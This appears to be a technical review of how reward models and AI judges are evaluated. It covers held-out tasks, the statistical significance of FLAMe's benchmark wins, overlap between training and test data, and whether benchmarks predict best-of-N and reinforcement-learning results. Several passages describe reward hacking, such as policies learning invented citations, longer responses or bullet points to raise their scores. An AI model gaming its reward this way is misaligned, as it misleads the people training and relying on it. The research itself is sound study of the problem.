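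Agreement still doesn't distinguish a pair that divides people from one they don't care about. If half of users strongly want the long answer about necklaces and half strongly want the short one, the scores will be close together, just as they would be if nobody cared. Simply training on both sets of verdicts may not help. In informal experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as plain-text formatting. Stating what each person wanted alongside the pair reduced the problem, because a preference for short answers no longer contradicts a preference for thorough ones.

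## How are held-out tasks chosen, and what can they prove?

A reward model can do well on data that resembles its training data and still fail on a new kind of question. To check for this, developers keep some tasks out of training and test the finished model on them. What a good score proves depends on how the held-out task differs from the training tasks.

### Four levels of separation

Suppose a model trains on ratings of whether news summaries are accurate. A test can differ from that training data at four levels:

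| What is new | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | Other summaries from the same dataset | The model learned how that project's raters decide, including any mistakes they share |
| The dataset | Another project's accuracy ratings | The model does not depend on one project's raters and guidelines |
| The type of task | Choosing the better of two poems | Skill at one kind of judgment carries over to another |
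| The underlying source | Articles and summary-writing models that appear nowhere in the training data | The model does not depend on familiar text |

A new type of task may still use sources the model saw in training. If a model trains on comparisons between two summaries and is then tested on rating one of them, it may rate that summary well only because it learned that the summary won.

Scores can drop a good deal when only the source of the text being judged changes. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) pooled human verdicts from nine datasets, sorted them by the age of the model that wrote each summary, and ran nine automatic fact-checkers on the summaries. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on the newest models' summaries than on the oldest models'. One checker, QAFactEval, fell from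 80.3% to 61.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The older models made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, while the newer models' errors were subtler. Results were mixed on XSum, another set of news articles.

### Withholding whole groups of tasks

Wei and colleagues set a strict standard for held-out tasks with FLAN in 2021. To test it on textual entailment, they removed every entailment dataset from training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one implies the other. They had to do a separate training run for each group of tasks they tested this way.

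Sanh and colleagues chose T0's held-out task types in advance, so they needed only one training run. These types were entailment, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A good score on a held-out type is evidence of transfer between types of task, since the model had few closely related examples to learn from.

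For FLAMe, Vu and colleagues held out individual benchmarks but left related tasks in training. For example, one held-out benchmark tests whether a judge can tell if a document supports a claim, while 20 entries in the training list concern factuality. An equivalent of FLAN's test would train a judge without those 20 entries and check whether it could still verify claims. Vu and colleagues report no such run, so their results are mostly evidence about new datasets and much weaker evidence about new types of task.

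### FLAMe's twelve benchmarks

The evaluation covers 53 tasks in 12 benchmarks. Most of the tasks come from RewardBench, which combines 23 datasets, and LLM-AggreFact, which combines 10 and tests whether documents support claims. HelpSteer is the only held-in benchmark, meaning that FLAMe trained on other examples from the same dataset. To save money on API calls, Vu and colleagues used 256 random examples per task, or the whole test if it was smaller, except for RewardBench, which they ran in full.

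The table compares FLAMe-24B with the same language model before this training. It also gives the best score among three FLAMe variants and the best among six other models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

| Benchmark | What the model judges | Before training | FLAMe-24B | Best FLAMe variant | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, maths and code | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
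| LLM-AggreFact | Support for claims | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| SummFeedback | Summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | Replies to instructions | 52.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| RankGen | Continuations of a text | 58.2 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| CoPoet | Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| ContrSearch | Continuations of a text | 46.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 57.5 |
| HHH | Helpful, honest and harmless replies | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
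| Dipper | Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.6 |
| LitTrans | Literary translations | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| LFQAEval | Long answers to questions | 70.3 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| HelpSteer (held-in) | Five attributes of a response | 20.0 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 41.3 |

FLAMe variants led on 8 of the 12 benchmarks and lost on HHH, Dipper, LitTrans and LFQAEval. No single variant led on all eight, so someone who wants to use one judge for everything should expect fewer wins. FLAMe-24B led on five. FLAMe-RM, which adds brief extra training on four preference datasets, led on six and tied on another. FLAMe-Opt-RM, whose training mixture Vu and colleagues tuned on RewardBench, led on three.

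The other models also had to follow FLAMe's prompt format, which FLAMe was trained on with millions of examples. Using the same prompt for every model may not be fair, because Tang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could substantially change ChatGPT's scores as a fact-checker. On SummFeedback, GPT-3.5 scored 15.6, GPT-4o 30.9 and Llama 3 50.8. Gaps that large between capable models may partly reflect how they handled the instructions.

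### Which wins could be chance?

With only 256 examples, a score depends noticeably on which examples happen to be in the sample. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ examples, about 95% of samples will give a score within this margin of it:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 256 examples and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.031, or about 6 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, it is less than 4 points. The gap between two models is more uncertain than either score, because both scores vary. Near 50%, the margin for the gap is almost 9 points if their errors are unrelated.

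FLAMe variants claimed five wins on held-out benchmarks with a single task. The published scores imply that CoPoet had 153 examples and ContrSearch had 113, which gives the following leads:

| Benchmark | Examples | Lead in examples | Lead in points | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummFeedback | 256 | 6 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | 256 | 7 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| RankGen | 256 | 9 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
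| CoPoet | 153 | 1 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| ContrSearch | 113 | 14 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Four of the five leads are well within the margin. The win on CoPoet comes down to one pair of poems.

These margins are somewhat too wide, because all the models judged the same examples and tend to find the same ones hard. A better test looks only at the examples that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are $b$ examples that only FLAMe got right and $c$ that only the other model got right, the lead is larger than chance would usually produce when

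$$b - c > 1.96\sqrt{b + c}$$

On RankGen, $b - c$ is 9, so the lead would pass only if the two models differed on at most 21 of the 256 examples. That is unlikely when each model gets about a third of the answers wrong. On ContrSearch, the lead would pass if they differed on up to about 50 of the 113 examples, which is quite plausible.

ContrSearch is therefore the only one of the five wins that may be real, and even that is uncertain. FLAMe-RM, which is FLAMe-24B trained for only 50 more steps, scored 57.5 on ContrSearch, the same as the best other models. Taking the best of three variants on each benchmark also makes a lucky win more likely. The four losses, by four to eight examples each, are just as uncertain.

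The larger benchmarks allow finer comparisons. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 prompts, so the margin of error on the difference between two models' averages is about 2 points. FLAMe-RM's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-4 is borderline, and FLAMe-24B's lead of 0.1 is too small to show a real difference. So is the half-point lead on LLM-AggreFact. The clearest win over other models is on HelpSteer, by 7.1 points with a margin of error of about 4, but FLAMe was trained on that dataset.

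However, sampling error cannot explain the improvement over the original model, which was 23 points on RewardBench and 26 on LLM-AggreFact. The training clearly made the model a better judge on those tests, but it remains to be established how new the tests were to the model.

### Training data that reappears in the tests

Vu and colleagues say that none of the tasks in the held-out benchmarks were in FLAMe's training data. But they define a task by its instructions and its dataset, so a test can count as a new task even if its texts or labels come from a project that FLAMe trained on.

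Vu and colleagues removed one clear overlap between FLAMe's training datasets and RewardBench. RewardBench originally had a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,000 comparisons from the test portions of four older datasets. FLAMe was trained on three of those datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, SHP's forum votes and the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. Vu and colleagues left out the whole section but kept the fourth dataset, HHH, as a separate benchmark.

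A less obvious case is SummFeedback, which also comes from Stiennon and colleagues. Vu and colleagues say they trained on its pairwise comparisons and kept its pointwise ratings for testing. The test task therefore differs from the training task, but the labels for both come from the same project. It isn't certain that they kept the two apart, because their list of training data includes both formats for this dataset.

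RewardBench's maths section also shares a source with FLAMe's training data. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes the section's 447 pairs from PRM800K, which is FLAMe's only source of maths judgments. Each pair compares a reference answer with an incorrect solution from a version of GPT-4. The pairs come from PRM800K's test portion, but Vu and colleagues do not say which portion they trained on, so at best the section tests FLAMe on new examples from a dataset it was trained on.

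Some of FLAMe's maths training pairs let a model pick the human solution by its style. This shortcut would also work on RewardBench, because its pairs are built in a similar way. New examples can't expose a shortcut if their answers are paired in the same way as those in the training data.

Maths counts for half of RewardBench's reasoning score and code for the other half. The code problems are new to FLAMe, but the task is not, since FLAMe also trained on choosing between correct and buggy programs. Breaking down the 23-point rise on RewardBench shows how much these familiar tasks matter:

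| RewardBench section | Before training | FLAMe-24B | Contribution to the overall rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89.9 | 94.7 | 1.2 |
| Chat Hard | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1.3 |
| Safety | 55.3 | 88.5 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning | 45.2 | 94.7 | 12.4 |

More than half of the rise comes from reasoning. Chat Hard improved by only 5 points, which could be chance because it has only 456 pairs. About 70% of those pairs are designed to fool judges, for example with a polished answer to a slightly different question, and nothing in FLAMe's training list obviously matches them.

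### The AggreFact overlap

LLM-AggreFact includes AggreFact, a collection of verdicts on summaries that Tang and colleagues built from nine datasets. Four of those nine are in FLAMe's training list: FRANK, QAGS, SummEval and the XSum hallucination annotations. They supply 2,760 of the 4,511 summaries in AggreFact's test set, or 61%. Tang and colleagues recommend comparing fact-checkers only on summaries from the newest models. If LLM-AggreFact uses only those summaries, the share is 44%.

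FLAMe may have trained on some of the human judgments in AggreFact's test set. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) annotated only 2,250 summaries, to test fact-checkers. Anyone who trains on FRANK without checking AggreFact's split could easily include AggreFact's test examples.

Separate datasets can also contain the same text. All nine datasets in AggreFact use articles from the same two news collections, and Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two datasets. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and the XSum annotations. Removing FRANK from training would therefore leave some of its summaries in the training data if the XSum annotations stayed.

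Tang and colleagues handled a similar overlap more strictly in their own comparison. The fact-checker DAE had trained on the XSum annotations, so they left out its scores for those summaries. Vu and colleagues could likewise have reported LLM-AggreFact results with and without AggreFact.

The overlap does not seem to explain FLAMe's narrow lead over GPT-4. On the summarisation part of LLM-AggreFact, which includes AggreFact, both models scored 85.3. FLAMe scored higher on claims from Wikipedia (77.7 against 71.6) and on claims in chatbot responses (82.3 against 79.6). But the overlap could account for some of FLAMe's improvement on summaries, from 68.2 before training to 85.3 after.

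Across the 12 benchmarks, the largest gains tend to come where the overlap with FLAMe's training is clearest. The four with the clearest overlap, RewardBench, LLM-AggreFact, SummFeedback and HelpSteer, rose by 23 to 35 points. Among the other eight, ContrSearch rose by 24 points, and the remaining seven changed by between −0.6 and 5.9. When the examples from all eight are pooled, the score rises from 61% to 66%, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the gain. FLAMe's training therefore helped on less familiar data, but much less than on RewardBench.

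Overlap is only one explanation for this pattern. The original model did worse than guessing on several of the tests that improved most, including RewardBench's reasoning section and LLM-AggreFact's Wikipedia claims, where it scored 28.9. Part of those gains may come from learning to answer in the required form. On tests of taste, human disagreement can also limit how high any judge scores. Training a second model without the overlapping sources would separate these explanations.

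### Searching for copied text

Checking dataset names reveals a shared source only if someone documented it. Decontamination compares the text itself, usually by searching the training data for passages that also appear in the tests and removing any matching examples.

A common method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, lists every run of 13 consecutive words in the test prompts and looks for the same runs in the training data. A 40-word prompt contains 28 such runs, and one match is enough to flag a record. Shorter runs would match many ordinary phrases by accident, while longer ones would miss lightly edited prompts.

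A 13-word match can be accidental. "Read the passage below and answer the question that follows in one sentence" has 13 words and could introduce thousands of unrelated passages. If one benchmark prompt used that wording, a strict filter would delete all of them. Reading a sample of the flagged records shows how often this happens, and leaving standard instructions out of the comparison reduces the problem.

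The method also misses copies that have been reworded. A test might ask, "A shop sells pens at £2 each and gives a tenth off orders over £50. How much do 30 pens cost?", while a training record asks for the price of 30 pens "if each costs £2 and orders above £50 get 10% off". The problem and its answer are the same, but the two texts share no run of 13 words. Translating a test question also removes the shared wording. Copies of prompts shorter than 13 words are missed too, unless the program handles them separately. One of RewardBench's safety prompts, "How do I best describe an assassination in a book I'm writing?", has 12 words.

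Comparing texts by meaning can catch more of these cases. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The curator then has to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as copies. Two questions about the price of pens may be copies, or different problems that both belong in the data.

The first version of Skywork's 80,000-pair preference collection included nearly 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with those in the RewardBench benchmark. The company removed these pairs from the second version, which Liu and colleagues used as the starting data for Skywork's later dataset, SynPref-40M.

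An overlap like this can affect many models, because developers reuse each other's data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. If a leaked prompt gets into a popular dataset, high scores from several teams are not independent evidence that the models generalise.

Developers also need to check the sets they hold back from their own data for overlap with the rest. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* reserved 24,806 confirmation pairs for its final comparisons but had to remove about 9% of them because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in its data.

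| Confirmation pairs that shared a prompt with | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The training set | 121 |
| The validation set | 904 |
| The test set | 1,252 |
| Any of the three | 2,245 |

Only 121 pairs, or about 0.5%, shared a prompt with the models' training data. Overlap with the other two sets does less direct harm, but it can still inflate a result if researchers used those sets to choose between models.

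Splitting the data by prompt from the start would have avoided the problem. Prompts often have several responses, so a random split of the pairs can put some of a prompt's pairs in training and others in the test. The 22,561 pairs that remained cover only 12,554 prompts, and treating every pair as independent would make the margin of error too small, so the researchers grouped pairs by prompt in their analysis.

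Even after this cleaning, only the individual examples in the confirmation set are new. Before the cleaning, 89% of its pairs came from two versions of UltraFeedback, which also supplied training data.

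## Do reward model benchmarks predict usefulness in practice?

Reward model benchmarks are a faster substitute for measuring whether a reward model will lead to better outputs. A typical reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to run through RewardBench 2, one of the main benchmarks. Measuring usefulness directly is slower because it requires using the model for its real purpose, either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and then testing the results.

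A good benchmark score does not guarantee good results in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model's only flaw is that it gives very high scores to responses that end with an invented citation. If 5% of responses do this, the flaw lowers the model's accuracy on a benchmark of pairs by at most about 5 points. In best-of-16 selection, the chance that at least one of the 16 responses has an invented citation is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and such a response will probably be selected. In reinforcement learning, the flaw leads to reward hacking, where training makes these high-scoring responses more common until perhaps nearly every response has an invented citation.

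### RewardBench's flaws

On RewardBench, a reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred response the higher score. A model can get some of these pairs right without judging quality. Vu and colleagues found that the longer response is the preferred one in 79.1% of the Chat pairs but only 6.5% of the maths pairs. Using only length, a program that picked the longer response in Chat and the shorter one in maths would score about 79% on Chat and up to 93.5% on maths.

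In the Safety section, the word "sorry" appears more often in preferred responses, because the right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal. But a model that always prefers an apology would choose wrongly on the 250 harmless questions that Lambert and colleagues included among the 740 Safety pairs.

Formatting also reveals which solution is correct in the maths pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can learn to prefer boxed answers. Wang and colleagues also object to the GPT-4 labels on some of the hard chat questions.

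RewardBench has also become too easy. The best open model scored 89.0 on an early version of the leaderboard, and top scores now exceed 95%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve.

### RewardBench 2 and the other benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench by many of the same authors, has 1,865 cases in six domains. The team took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots so that developers could not have trained on them. They also checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models.

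| Domain | Cases | What the reward model should prefer | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The response that obeys a rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program that checks the rule |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution | The most common answer from several models, then a manual check |
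| Safety | 450 | The right choice between helping and refusing | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The response that answers the question asked | Rejected responses come from altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer over any incorrect one | Manual writing and checking |

Outside the Ties domain, each case has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. This makes the test harder, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would beat all three incorrect responses only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

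The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown". If it strongly preferred "red", reinforcement learning would teach the language model to give only that answer.

RewardBench 2 also has weaknesses. Language models assigned the Factuality labels, and people only spot-checked them. The overall score weights the six domains equally, regardless of how many cases each contains, so one Ties case counts almost five times as much as one Focus case.

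Scores can also rise a lot when a judge learns what counts as correct on the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model study 100 cases from each domain and write reusable instructions for judging the rest. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 68.3 to 86.8 on the five domains other than Ties, without any training. Its Safety score rose from 68.0 to 96.4, probably in part because the instructions explained when a refusal counts as correct. The method also improved best-of-N selection, so not all of the gain was specific to the benchmark.

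Four other benchmarks are in common use:

- PPE has one part built from real people's votes between chatbots and another that tests whether a reward model can pick correct answers to questions from five existing tests.
- RM-Bench covers the same areas as RewardBench but varies the style of the responses, so that a plain correct answer may compete with a polished wrong one.
- RMB uses real users' prompts with preferences labelled by language models, and includes a test in which the best response has to beat several others.
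- JudgeBench takes its pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

RM-Bench shows especially clearly that a reward model can score well on RewardBench and still be biased by style. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong response, it usually chose that response and scored only 42.1, while guessing would score 50.

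### Best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. They had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they took the response it scored highest and measured how often that response was right or, for open-ended chat, how good it was.

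The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with these results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Scores in the factuality domain were the most predictive overall, and maths scores were particularly good at predicting results in maths and coding. The correlation was weaker for PopQA, a test of factual recall, and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions.

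The 0.87 correlation partly reflects the experiment's design. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The team also chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses. Stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less, so a developer with a strong model should expect the benchmark to be a less reliable predictor.

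Vu and colleagues tested FLAMe by using it to choose among programs that CodeGen-16B, an older code-writing model, had written for the problems in HumanEval. The share of problems solved rose from 21.2% to 31.1%, or about 16 more of the 164 problems. This is better evidence of usefulness than a score on preference pairs, because tests determined whether each chosen program worked. But CodeGen-16B fails most of the time, which leaves a lot of room for a judge to help.

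Vu and colleagues also measured FLAMe's biases with CoBBLEr, which tests whether a judge favours, for example, the first response, the longer one or its own writing. FLAMe's average bias was 0.13, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 (lower is better). But FLAMe's self-preference score was still higher than that of a judge choosing at random. Neither check involved training a language model on FLAMe's verdicts, and a consistent bias can do the most harm in such training.

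### Reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model being trained, called the policy, was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
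| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts, decent scores | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identifies reward models that are too poor to use, but above a score of about 50, it barely predicts which one will train the best policy. The nine models in the first row span 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies span only 1.2 points, and the second-lowest scorer produced the best policy. All nine policies did about as well as a version of Tulu that was trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, and scored 60.3.

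The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave the best results in best-of-16 selection. In PPO they barely improved the policy, one of them by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which had different starting points even though both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

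The published figures give a correlation of about 0.72 between RewardBench 2 scores and the policy's final score across all 17 runs, but about 0.21 without the worst reward model. Malik and colleagues found the same limitation in RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE when they ran the 17 reward models on them.

### Similar scores, different policies

Liu and colleagues tested the reward models they built from SynPref-40M in a smaller training comparison. They trained two policies, each with four reward models, and averaged the results over four tests of chat ability. The first three reward models in the table score within 1.2 points of each other on RewardBench.

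| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork model, Llama 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork model, Gemma 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| SynPref-40M model, Qwen 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| SynPref-40M model, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

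The Llama policy performed worse with the first reward model than with supervised fine-tuning alone, while the third reward model improved it by 5 points. A developer choosing by RewardBench would have picked the 27-billion-parameter reward model over the 4-billion-parameter one and got a worse policy.

These results are good evidence that RewardBench can no longer separate strong reward models. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark ranks them wrongly, because a gap of 1.2 points on about 3,000 pairs could easily be due to chance. The fourth model, which is clearly ahead on RewardBench, also trained the best policies.

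The average of all seven benchmarks ranks the four reward models correctly for both policies, as do RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the human-vote part of PPE individually. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only four reward models and the two newer ones came from the same dataset. Any benchmark on which that dataset helps would get most of the order right. Liu and colleagues also took the training prompts from their own pool of preference data. Results from Malik and colleagues suggest that familiar prompts give a reward model an advantage, which the newer models would have had here.

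The comparison also complicates the advice to match the reward model to the policy. A reward model built on Qwen did better than one built on Llama for the Llama policy, and the best reward model for the Qwen policy was built on Llama. The quality of the reward model can therefore matter more than whether it matches the policy, at least on tests of chat ability.

### Which errors matter?

To explain why accuracy predicts training results so poorly, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the average for the policy's responses to that prompt, and usually less likely when it is below. Suppose the average is 3, and a reward model gives the better of two responses a 1 and the worse a 2. The ranking is wrong, but training will usually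 make both responses less likely.

Some reward model mistakes help the policy learn. In a simplified experiment, the best response was worth 1, a more common but mediocre response was worth 0.8, and everything else was worth −1. With accurate rewards, the policy stayed on the mediocre response for a long time. When the reward model wrongly gave that response −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

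Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the usual accuracy measure. A pair counts as correct if

$$r_{\text{rejected}} < \max(r_{\text{preferred}}, \bar{V})$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. In the example, 2 is less than 3, so the mistake is forgiven. The measure depends on the policy, so the same reward model can get a different result for each language model it might train.

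They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true quality of the responses, but saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the results and when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

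### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

Generative judges' written explanations offer another way to predict training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores were within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The same policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B but got much worse when trained with RRM-32B.

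A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. One reply is better because it is sympathetic, but the judge chooses it because it has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to write bullet points. Of the two judges tested on examples from HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had faulty reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40.0%.

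Lai and colleagues then calculated a stricter score, which counts a verdict as correct only if its explanation also matches a reference explanation. Across the judges they used for training, this score correlated with the policy's final performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

That difference depends heavily on one of the seven judges compared, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still looks useful, mainly because it identified the judge that caused the collapse. But it requires a strong language model (Gemini 3 Pro in this case) to write and compare the explanations, and it cannot be applied to scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

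None of these studies has found a benchmark that reliably predicts training results for every policy. A benchmark seems to predict best when it resembles the intended use, as RewardBench 2's maths domain did for maths. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge by individual users' preferences, similarly reports that its scores are more closely linked than those of other benchmarks to the results of both best-of-N selection and PPO.

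A short trial run can reveal problems that a benchmark misses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better policy. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its scores by writing longer responses, whereas with a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable. The trial has to measure the policy with something other than the reward model being tested. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, for example, the reward rose steadily under both judges, even though one of the policies was collapsing.

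## How much weight should each dataset get in training?

A developer can also use benchmarks and trial runs to choose between training mixtures. The main choice is each task's mixture weight, the relative rate at which training draws examples from that task. If a curator draws at random from the pooled records, the largest datasets dominate, and many datasets are large only because their labels were cheap. MNLI has about 390,000 sentence pairs, while a study that paid specialists to judge each answer might have 2,000 records.

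### Capped proportional sampling

For FLAMe-24B, Vu and colleagues drew from each task in proportion to its size, but counted no task as larger than a fixed cap. The rule comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's T5. If task $i$ has $n_i$ examples and the cap is $K$, the task's share of training is

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

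where the sum runs over all the tasks. FLAMe's cap is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Suppose a collection has tasks of 1,000,000, 50,000 and 2,000 examples. With the cap, they count as 65,536, 50,000 and 2,000, which add up to 117,536. The largest task then gets 65,536 / 117,536, or 55.8%.

| Rule | 1,000,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
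| Proportional, capped at 65,536 | 55.8% | 42.5% | 1.7% |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 78.8% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Temperature scaling, an alternative in the T5 paper, raises each dataset's proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Higher values of T bring the shares closer together.

The cap mainly helps the middle task here. The smallest task still gets only a twenty-fifth of the middle one's share, because both are below the cap. Equal shares would help the smallest task much more, but its examples would be repeated often enough for the model to memorise them. FLAMe-24B trained for 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 960,000 examples in all. In a run of that length, each of the smallest task's 2,000 examples would appear about 160 times with equal shares and about eight times with the cap.

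By the same arithmetic, FLAMe-24B trained on at most 18% of the 5.3 million judgments in its collection. The published breakdown therefore shows the proportions of the data available, which may be quite different from those used in training. MNLI, for instance, would be weighted as if it had only about a sixth of its examples.

Because the cap applies to each task, splitting a dataset into several tasks can raise its weight. HelpSteer's five attributes form five tasks of about 37,000 ratings each. All are below the cap, so together they count as about 186,000 examples, whereas a single combined task would be capped at 65,536.

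In the T5 experiments, raising the cap from 2¹⁷ to 2¹⁸ barely changed the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests (81.6 versus 81.7). Temperature scaling scored 81.9 with T = 2 but only 77.2 with T = 8, which makes the shares much closer to equal. GLUE does not involve judging responses, and Vu and colleagues report no results for any cap but their own.

Results on preference data are less consistent, and neither pooling everything nor giving each dataset an equal share is a safe default for every collection. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Equal shares did better on a combination of UltraFeedback and a safety dataset, with an average score of 53.2 against 49.4. They did worse on a combination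 of chat, coding and safety data, at 45.0 against 51.0, mostly because coding scores fell sharply.

### Why extra weight on one task can hurt another

All the tasks in a mixture change the same model parameters, so training on one can undo progress on another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe the effect of one small training step on task $e$ as

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\left[w_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} w_d\,(g_e \cdot g_d)\right]$$

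Here $L_e$ is the loss on task $e$, $\eta$ is the step size and $w$ is a task's weight. The gradient $g$ measures how a task's loss changes with each parameter. The product $g_e \cdot g_d$ is positive if the same parameter changes improve both tasks, and negative if a change that improves one makes the other worse.

If tasks $e$ and $d$ have $\lVert g_e\rVert^2 = 1$ and $g_e \cdot g_d = -0.5$, then with weights of 0.5 each, the bracket is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the loss on task $e$ falls. With weights of 0.2 for $e$ and 0.8 for $d$, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the loss on task $e$ rises even though the model is still training on it.

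Su and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter generative judge on one kind of data at a time, using reinforcement learning, and tested each version on RewardBench:

| Training data | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Maths only | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Code only | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Safety only | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

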